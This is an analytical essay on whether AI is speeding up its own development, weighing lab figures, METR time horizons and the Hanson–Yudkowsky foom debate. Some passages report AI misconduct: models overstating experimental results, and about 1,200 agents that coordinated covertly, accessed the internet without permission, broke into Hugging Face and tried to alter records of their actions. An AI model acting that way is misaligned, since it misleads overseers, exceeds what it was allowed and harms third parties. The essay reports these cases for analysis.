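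### What 90 percent of the code and 26 percent of the research mean

Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae reported on the filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

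Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate how much of the work AI was leading rather than assisting with.

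Both figures are good evidence that AI does useful work in AI research, but neither measures how much faster the research goes. The code figure measures who typed the code, and an engineer who used to spend an afternoon writing a program may now spend it checking one. A discussion on LessWrong of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, shows why even a very large rise in code output can come with little speedup in research. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could produce only twice as much code. If output rises much more than that, engineers must be doing less of the other work for each piece of code, or writing code that previously wasn't worth the time. Kwa was discussing an earlier eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers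 produced, and the argument applies even more strongly to a 45-fold rise.

In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because someone may finish 20 small tasks in the time five used to take but care about only six of them.

If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). A larger speed-up would require AI to also help with the work that people lead, which the figure doesn't count. The figure could also overstate the speed-up, because Claude could lead all of the research and still do it more slowly than people would. Models related to Claude did the rating, and a model that overestimates how much it understands of a project may also overestimate how much of the project it led.

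The two figures do show how fast work is shifting from people to AI. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is at least a 26-fold increase, and only a very large rating error could account for it.

### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that having AI write most of a company's code is not enough to speed up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company reported no significant speed-up. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and investment in its organisation.

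In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

These statements may be compatible. If ideas have been getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without new help, so AI could account for a large part of the gains while the index keeps rising at its usual rate. The speed-up may also have begun after the data in the October account ended, or Kavukcuoglu, whose company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, may have meant only that AI helps with the work.

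The comparison with Anthropic is harder to dismiss. Both companies have strong models and use them heavily, yet only Anthropic reports that its progress has roughly doubled. Some of the difference may come from measurement, since the companies use different indexes. Some may also be real, if Anthropic's models are better at research or its researchers have reorganised their work around them. David and Wright similarly found that electric motors raised output much more once manufacturers had redesigned their factories. Until several developers report on the same index, with their unreleased models included, a doubling at one company is weak evidence about the whole industry.

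### When AI has to do the research itself

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested two models by asking them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the improvement from the human method, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

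Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, and their training data already included the human method. The test is hard to repeat because Epoch AI needs an important discovery that is too recent to be in the model's training data, and each new generation's training data covers more discoveries.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks, on research questions that people had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering on two such questions. The researchers who had done the original work judged the agents' results and rejected both.

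The samples are tiny, with two models in one test and two questions in the other, but the results fit METR's description of Anthropic, where AI carries out experiments well and people decide which ones are worth doing. METR found the same pattern in its own tests. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

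None of this contradicts a doubling of progress. A researcher who has ten ideas a month and used to test two of them benefits greatly from an assistant that can test all ten, even if the assistant never has a good idea. But the benefit runs out once the researcher has tested everything worth testing. After that, faster progress requires AI that can choose good problems, and the direct tests have so far shown little sign that it can.

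### What time horizons add

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. For each model, METR then fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success and finds the length at which that chance is one half. The people know their field but not the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone familiar with the project might need much less. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, which is usually a fraction of the time a person needs.

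*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks. The old tasks were too short to give reliable results above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

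This progress is very fast, but a steady doubling time is not acceleration. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of about four months for the earlier version of the measurement. If the time horizon had sped up as much as Anthropic's AECI scores, the doubling time would have fallen to about two months. It fell only to 3.6, a change small enough that the method could explain it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons of individual models could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

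The time horizon might miss a speed-up that AECI shows for two reasons. First, the time horizon covers public models from all developers, whereas METR's highest AECI figure depends on Anthropic's unreleased ones. Second, equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

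The horizon was an hour in March 2025, so at four months per doubling it would have been about seven and a half minutes in March 2024. Models were therefore still crossing the easy stretch during the first months of METR's baseline period. If their horizon has kept doubling at the same rate since then, when progress is harder, their underlying ability must be growing faster than it was. This is evidence of a real speed-up, but it can't show how large the speed-up is or whether AI caused it.

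### Is the rate feeding on itself?

Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links, which makes it easier to see what the new evidence covers.

- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.
- More labour produces more research, even without more chips. Here he changed his mind only a little. A doubling of progress through labour rules out the strictest view of the compute shortage, on which extra researchers add almost nothing. It doesn't rule out a shortage that begins to bite later.
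- More research produces better AI. Some recent progress came because improvements were easier to find than before, for example in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. That suggests this link is somewhat stronger too.

Davidson adds an argument for anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up. If progress doubled without much extra labour from AI, then each unit of research must have been producing more progress than people thought, which also strengthens the loop. So anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must believe that at least one link in the loop is stronger than expected, unless the faster progress was a lucky run, which does happen in research. He concludes that AI will take over AI research sooner than he had thought, and he raises his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion more moderately.

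Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project drew a bolder conclusion. They calculate that the speed-up METR found puts the world five months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario the group had published. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for AI-led research and also projected near-full automation, plausibly by the end of 2027. Both forecasts assume that the next stretch of research will be about as easy to automate as the last. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since most of the remaining work is choosing what to work on.

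Cotra's last step matters here because, if ideas get harder to find, a single increase in research labour speeds up progress only for a while. Suppose AI had multiplied labour tenfold and then stopped improving. Researchers would get through the accessible ideas sooner, and progress would drift back towards its old pace. AI's help must therefore keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. In the two years from October 2025 to October 2027, Anthropic would make as much progress as it previously made in about three years if a twofold speed-up faded after one year, four if it lasted both years, and six if the rate doubled again for the second year.

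METR's data cover only the first of those two years, when all three paths look alike. The evidence strongly supports the claim that AI does useful work in AI research. It moderately supports the claim that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, and more weakly supports the same claim about other developers. As for whether faster progress is causing further acceleration, the evidence mostly shows that nobody has found an obstacle yet. The answer depends on whether *r* is above 1 when chips are scarce, and one year of faster progress can't show that.

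More data may not quickly settle the disagreement over how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that experts who disagreed started from different assumptions and could often fit the same evidence into their own views. For example, someone who expects bottlenecks can see METR's doubling as the easy part of automation, while someone who expects an explosion can see it as the beginning. It helps to decide beforehand which observations would count against each view.

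If AI comes to lead half of Anthropic's research and then three-quarters, and AECI still rises at about twice the old rate, something other than labour is holding progress back. If the rate rises along with AI's share while the supply of chips grows as before, AI's improvements are probably speeding up further improvements. If a repeat of Epoch AI's test showed that models could match a human discovery they had never read about, it would remove the best reason to think that automation will stall at choosing problems. A company could also learn a lot by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their discoveries with those of its other teams, though it would be reluctant to do this while racing competitors.

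METR warns that Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks behind AECI, so better measurements are needed. Kaplan has published Anthropic's record on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and OpenAI has published its own. Loss doesn't depend on a set of test questions that models can come to answer almost perfectly. But it wouldn't show a speed-up in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

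Outsiders would also need to see unreleased models. If they saw only the public ones, the past year at Anthropic could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

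## Why did Hanson and others expect gradual and widely shared progress?

Robin Hanson thought AI was a long way off but expected very fast change once it arrived, though people often remember him as saying AI would be slow. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he predicted that some time in the next few centuries the world economy would probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. An economy that doubled every three months would grow eightfold in nine months, which is how long Congress took to respond to Elixir Sulfanilamide.

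Hanson agreed with people who worry about AI that change would be rapid once AI could replace nearly all human workers, but he disputed that it would start in one place. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he expected it "to be spread across the world". His forecast is therefore one of the fast and diffuse cases. Most of his arguments, if they succeed, rule out foom but still allow many developers to advance quickly at the same time.

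### Engelbart's head start

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until it can undercut most industries at once. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. People have always used tools to make better tools, and the resulting bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

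The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea years before almost anyone else and a skilled team to carry it out, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of makers and users.

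Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't improve the brain that does the inventing, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the inventor. He proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list of things that let one competitor get far ahead. By this he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

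Engelbart is a weaker precedent now than he was in 2008. AI has written 90 percent of the code at one company, which Engelbart's tools could not do, and METR's doubling at Anthropic is a bigger effect than those tools seem to have had on his own team's productivity. But Hanson was right that progress depends on a wider community. Today's AI grew out of decades of published research, other people's chips and a huge supply of human writing, and no small group could have produced all of that.

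### Is AI research unusually lumpy?

*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. A team that finds a large advance in AI could jump far ahead of its rivals, but if progress comes in thousands of small steps, no team finds more than a modest share, and the others can copy most of what it finds. Hanson thinks the main reason to expect progress to concentrate in one system would be that AI is unusually lumpy.

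Hanson thinks the history of innovation is evidence against sudden leaps in AI. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he recalled a record of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800. Progress wasn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect.

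He also used academic citations, on the assumption that a bigger advance attracts more of them. A paper in *Science* had compared how citations vary within different disciplines. Because some disciplines cite far more than others, it divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. Most disciplines then fell on the same curve. Hanson argued that if AI research were lumpier than other research, its curve should look different, with more of the citations going to a few papers. He said this evidence could change his mind, but he expected recent machine learning to look ordinary.

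The test has a weakness, which Hanson himself raised. Citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field and not on how big it is. If so, every field would produce the same curve, however lumpy its progress, because every field has a best paper and a hundredth-best paper. Hanson thought this unlikely and suggested also looking at the value of patents.

A reader raised a more serious objection, using the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements led up to it, and none of them increased the size of the explosion on its own, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. So research can proceed in small steps while its effects arrive all at once. Citations measure those steps, but the danger depends on what the finished system can do. Hanson had allowed for a similar jump in an August 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, where he said that foom might begin when a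 system crossed a natural threshold, without any great insight.

Yudkowsky's evidence for lumpiness was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its makers gave it none of what people had learned about Go over the centuries, yet it improved very fast and played better than the versions that had used human games. Yudkowsky said it showed that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM."

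Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size happen. Two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. By 2019 he readily called AlphaGo a lump, but he thought it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. His reply is reasonable for the typical advance but less reassuring about the largest possible one, because foom has to happen only once, and Hanson accepts that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were large lumps.

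On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's view seemed impossible to refute. He asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending" if Hanson could dismiss every advance as narrow. Hanson's answer was the citation test, which does address the complaint, though a study of past papers can't detect a large advance that nobody has made yet.

### One insight or a box of tools?

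Go is a narrow field, and Hanson expects jumps in narrow fields to average out. In his 2022 post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he wrote that change is often lumpy within a small area of technology but smoother over a wider one. If thinking consisted of 100 separate tasks and an insight made AI three times as good at one of them, average ability would rise by only 2 percent. Foom would require an insight that improved nearly all mental tasks at once, and Hanson says that category is even broader than "energy" or "transport".

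Hanson doubts that such an insight exists, because he doubts there is any single essence of being better at thinking. He told AI Impacts that intelligence is more like a large collection of tools, most of them fairly specialised. Academic subjects often reduce to a few simple principles, but animals and industries improve through many small changes. He gave the example of insects, and thought researchers in 2019 still couldn't reproduce all the small, messy things an insect does reliably in a complicated environment, even with enough computing power.

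Part of Yudkowsky's case in the 2008 debate works as an answer to this. He distinguished between a design and the process that produces it. A cat is immensely complicated, but the natural selection that produced it involves little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. Likewise, a mind might be a huge box of tools made by a simple process, and improving that process could improve all the tools together. Yudkowsky thought humans had gained an improvement of this kind over chimpanzees. Hanson instead reads the research on human origins as showing that several modest changes to the brain made language and cultural learning possible.

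On this point, modern AI supports Yudkowsky more than Hanson. Jumps average out only if they happen independently, and in machine learning they often don't. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compared the two men's predictions about fifteen years after their debate began, notes that an improvement to the transformer would help with speech, language and images alike. One good idea can therefore improve performance on many of the 100 tasks in the same year.

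But the comparison mentions this as a point in Hanson's favour. An improvement that works on speech as well as images will probably also work in a competitor's system, so rivals can catch up by copying it. General methods therefore make fast progress more likely, while reducing the chance that one project gets far ahead of the rest.

### One team against everyone else

In a 2017 post, Hanson listed what foom requires. A team that is tiny on a global scale must find a big improvement to its AI, and the better AI must quickly help the team find several more. Meanwhile, the rest of the world, including every other AI team, must improve much less. Within hours to months, the team's system must become better than everyone else combined at innovating or at stealing resources, and take over.

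Hanson stresses that expecting one small team to beat all the rest combined is a much stronger claim than expecting machines to become far smarter than people, or to do so soon. Someone could even believe that a world full of smart machines will innovate much faster than today's and still have no reason to expect one team to pull so far ahead.

In 2008 Hanson had listed what determines how far the leading competitor gets ahead. Competitors stay closer when they can copy one another, share standards and depend on one another for supplies. They spread out when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when earlier wins help with later ones, or when the first to arrive can seize and hold something valuable. Hanson thought copying explained much of the historical record. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but farming and industry spread more evenly because by then people could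 learn what others were doing.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list but disagreed about how easily AI projects could copy each other's improvements. In 2008 AI projects had almost nothing in common, so he thought it would be easier for an AI to rewrite its own code than to sell the change to an AI built on different code. He thought the improvements, and the further gains that built on them, were "likely to stay local". He added that an AI that took over the world's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

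In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compared the fear of one dominant AI to the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would merge into a few giant monopolies. Economists have since studied why firms grow large. A firm gains by making something itself when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, it usually does better to buy from another firm. According to Hanson, most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge.

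The same post discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services, often from separate companies. One service might design systems and another might test them, with no single agent improving itself. Rohin Shah objected that in deep learning, one system trained on a whole task tends to outperform an assembly of parts. He has been right so far, since the leading companies sell general models that write programs, translate and answer medical questions. But a product this broad doesn't have to come from a large insight, and several companies have built one.

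Hanson's argument that a small team is unlikely to out-innovate the world is harder to apply to large AI companies. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if AI reached expert level. The idea that such a company could outdo everyone else is no longer absurd on its face, but its rivals would also have the equivalent of millions of researchers.

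### Limits between the laboratory and the workplace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, but for different reasons. Their April 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is mainly about what slows progress after new methods are invented, as companies turn them into products and people change how they work, whereas Hanson's arguments are mainly about where new methods come from.

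Self-driving cars are their best example of the limit on products. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, could learn a game in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, by collecting data as they drive, but this took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely release each new version onto many more roads at once. In other industries, much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads, so each organisation has to learn separately.

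To study adoption, they looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, for example to set insurance prices or assess criminals. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly out of caution. A hospital tool made by Epic to predict sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

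The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most careful adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The number of hours people spend using AI may also matter little, since an official could use it to set a country's tariffs in a single sitting.

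The two sides are partly talking about different adopters. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, while Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. AI companies matter most for self-improvement, and the AI Futures Project's reply is clearly right about them, since Anthropic did not need decades to hand most of its programming to Claude. Google DeepMind's steadier record shows that adoption doesn't guarantee faster progress, but slow adoption didn't cause that record.

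The reply points out that a teenager can learn to drive in 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. If AI takes much longer, that is because it learns less from each example, and nobody has shown that this can't improve. This is a good answer about learning to drive, but people also have to find out whether the car is safe. About 1.1 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle-miles, so a fleet of driverless cars has to cover hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can tell from deaths alone whether it is safer. A smarter AI would not shorten that distance, though a bigger fleet would cover it sooner and data on minor crashes would help. Such limits are only partly reassuring, because they slow the discovery of harms as well as the spread of benefits.

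Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's role in AI research would grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement began. The AI Futures Project agreed. Its forecasts contain no jumps, but their curves get very steep, and it compared them to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI won't necessarily keep resembling earlier technologies.

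Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits don't imply that progress will be widely shared. A single company could own the best model while the world took thirty years to make full use of it. Their argument for gradual change is strongest for harms that require widespread use of AI, such as mass unemployment.

### Whose forecasts did better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched some 700 pages of the debate and related writing for predictions that later events could test. It asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened, and concluded that Hanson probably did a little better. The last column of the table updates its verdicts to late 2026.

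| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better forecast by about 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it promising to type in millions of facts by hand, as the Cyc project did? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky | No change |
| Which comes first, AI or a copy of a human brain in software? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky | Clearer still |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson | No change |
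| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson | Still yes, though companies keep more secret |
| What matters more, algorithms or compute? | Algorithms, by far | Compute and accumulated knowledge | Hanson | Less clear |

Designs converged much as Hanson expected. Most leading systems now use transformers, and researchers can sometimes combine two versions of a model just by averaging the numbers inside them. Yudkowsky had thought that two AIs' ideas about an apple would effectively be in different languages. Hanson's predictions did best on the question he cared about most, concentration, which both table rows about sharing address.

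Yudkowsky's predictions about compute have held up badly. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in machine learning doubled about every six months, and progress depended heavily on it. Kaplan attributes more recent progress mainly to better algorithms, which would partly support Yudkowsky, but a leading AI still needs more hardware than would fit in a basement.

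If self-improving AI needs a lot of compute, a lone genius with a desktop computer couldn't build it, and a takeoff would be easier to see coming. But the need for compute would also concentrate development in the few companies that can afford the chips.

Hanson made his worst forecast in 2019, after the 2008 debate, when he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. His reasoning rested partly on lumpiness, meaning how much progress depends on a few big discoveries rather than many small ones. If AI will take 200 years on average and depends on one big discovery that could come at any time, the chance that it comes next year is about half a percent, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead depends on 100 small discoveries, made one after another and each taking two years on average, the total is still about 200 years,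 but the lucky and unlucky steps mostly cancel out. The typical error is then only about 20 years, so it is almost impossible for AI to arrive surprisingly early.

The arithmetic is sound, but it needs a good estimate of the average. Hanson based his on what AI researchers told him about how far their own fields had advanced, and on the history of earlier booms. He counted waves of excitement about automation in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each with impressive demonstrations, and saw little sign that the current one was different. He also believed nearly all experienced researchers would say AI was not close.

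Seven years later, Clark puts the chance at over 60 percent that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is more cautious, giving a little under 30 percent for the full automation of AI research by the same date, about double its author's previous estimate. AI could automate AI research without matching people at everything, and both forecasts could be wrong. But models now complete 27-hour software tasks, which would have surprised anyone who took Hanson's century-long timeline seriously in 2019.

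Hanson's error came partly from his argument that a field that has taken many years to get halfway is unlikely to finish in the next five. That is true if people do about the same amount of work each year, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of AI papers published each year has been doubling in less than two years. At that rate, about half of all AI papers ever written are less than two years old. If every paper contributed equally to progress, a field that had taken 70 years to get halfway would finish in two more. The true figure must be longer, because papers are a poor measure of progress and ideas get harder to find. But when the amount of work done each year keeps doubling, the time a field has already taken doesn't reliably show how much longer it will take.

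AI arrived earlier than Hanson expected because compute grew very fast and many researchers made improvements that others copied, not because someone made one giant breakthrough. He described this kind of progress quite well but was badly wrong about how long it would take.

Hanson's 2022 post described more fully what he expected if AI developed like earlier technologies. He expected many competing suppliers to offer AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. That has held up fairly well, though fewer companies offer the most capable systems than "many" suggests. He also expected companies to specialise in different tasks, but they have built general models that compete on the same ones. Finally, he expected abilities to improve no faster than customers could usefully apply them. This is the most doubtful of his expectations, given the progress on benchmarks in 2026.

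### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

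The rise could have been gradual, even though it looks like a lump. Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent chance of success, and its odds double every month. Its score then goes 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56 and 72 percent. Somebody who checked only after four months and after eight would see a leap from 14 to 72 percent, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout. Scores from March and November alone can't show whether there was a breakthrough in between.

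Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, over about eight months, which is slightly less time than Congress took to deal with the elixir. A rule written in March for AI that couldn't do these tasks would have been out of date by Christmas. But this is one test, and developers can work towards a test once they know about it. A model might do much better on ARC-AGI-3 without becoming much more useful or dangerous, and doubling its odds of success on a test doesn't mean its general ability has doubled.

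Converting the gap between the two companies' scores into time also gives a measure of how concentrated progress was. A score of 79 percent means odds of about 3.8 to 1, and 70.3 percent means about 2.4 to 1, so the leader's odds are about 1.6 times as high. At the pace needed to get from 1 to 79 percent in eight months, that is a lead of about three weeks. If one project had gone foom in the summer, its score would have risen sharply while its rival's stayed near the bottom.

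The difference may be even smaller than three weeks. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That change in setup raised its score by nearly 30 points, more than three times the gap between the companies.

A small lead could still grow if AI began to speed up its own development. With an *r* of 1.5, the calculation in which a three-month head start grows into a nearly eightfold lead after 26 months would give a three-week head start a lead of about 1.8 times. That would be a large commercial advantage, but far short of outdoing the rest of the world combined. The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, which Hanson would think unlikely.

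A public test covers only released models, and a company could have a much better one that it uses only for its own research. Two companies with similar scores are also far fewer than the many suppliers Hanson had in mind, and one merger or theft could leave a single leader. The ARC-AGI-3 results still suggest that he was right to expect rivals to stay close together, and that their closeness did not slow them down.

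## If progress is gradual, is it safe to wait and correct problems as they appear?

Robin Hanson, who doubted foom, argued in an August 2017 post on Overcoming Bias that a low chance of it can imply "a much lower social value from working on AI risk now". He thought the people who build an AI system have good reason to keep it under control, as the founders of a company do, but he saw little need for the rest of society to work on this decades ahead. The only other motive he recognised was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, which he thought very hard and perhaps not worth attempting.

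### Hanson's case for waiting

Later work would be better informed, because people learn to control things by handling them. In another post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson observed that nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. He thought people were now similarly ignorant about future AI, so they should mostly save their resources for later or get better at controlling existing ventures. One commenter under the 2017 post added that AI systems would start out small and weak, and people could use the friendlier ones to help control the rest.

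Later work would also be better funded. If the world economy doubles every fifteen years, savings that grow at the same rate increase about a hundredfold in a century. Someone who expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, as Hanson did in 2019, could save the money for later researchers, who would have about a hundred times the budget and real systems to study.

Recent events support the point about knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People survived this failure, noticed it, and now have a real case to study. Olson (2026) reports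 in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

In November, three members of Congress published the outline of a safety bill. One of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). So far, trial and error is working as its defenders say it should, with lawmakers responding to problems that have appeared.

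But waiting works only if there is enough time. Savings that grow a hundredfold in a century grow by only 15 percent in three years. A lesson from a real system helps only if people can apply it before the next system makes it obsolete. In 2017 Hanson was writing about innovations he thought might be many decades or centuries away, so he could assume there was enough time. His conclusion depends on foom being unlikely and on the problem developing slowly enough for late work to arrive in time, and evidence against foom doesn't establish the second condition.

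### Gradual progress can still be fast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, defined a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Many people in the field have used this definition since. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A slow takeoff in this sense means only that a few years of extraordinary growth would come before a year of even faster growth. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would arrive before incredibly powerful AI and would already be changing the economy by then. He still thought an intelligence explosion was very likely.

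Hanson's own forecast, a transition of about a decade to an economy that doubles every few months, probably counts as slow too. To see what such a decade might be like, suppose the doubling time shortens by the same proportion each year, from 15 years at the start to three months at the end. (This path is only an illustration. Hanson gave the length of the transition and the growth rates on either side of it.)

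| Years into the transition | Time for world output to double, at that moment's growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years |
| 2 | 6.6 years |
| 4 | 2.9 years |
| 6 | 15 months |
| 8 | 7 months |
| 10 | 3 months |

On this path, world output completes its first four-year doubling at about the end of year five and its first one-year doubling soon after the end of year seven. By Christiano's definition this is a slow takeoff, but the two milestones are only about two years apart. Output doubles between nine and ten times over the decade, and more than half of those doublings come in the last two years. If a legislature took the first four-year doubling as its signal to act and then spent five years on a bill, as Congress did with the 1938 drug law, the new law would arrive just as output began to double every three months.

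Hanson thought a decade was "plenty of time" for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal AI whose behaviour had drifted from what its owners wanted. That may be enough time to notice the problem, but understanding it could take longer. People knew that steamboat boilers exploded long before they understood why. Hanson also said that another transition, to even faster growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two. People would then have to apply what they had learned from the first transition to an economy that had changed again.

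World output is also a late signal of AI progress. A company could use a far superhuman system in its own laboratory for some time before it had much effect on economic statistics. Output could therefore grow gradually while the most capable AI improves rapidly, so evidence about AI systems themselves is more useful for judging how much time there is to correct problems.

### Eighteen months is five doublings

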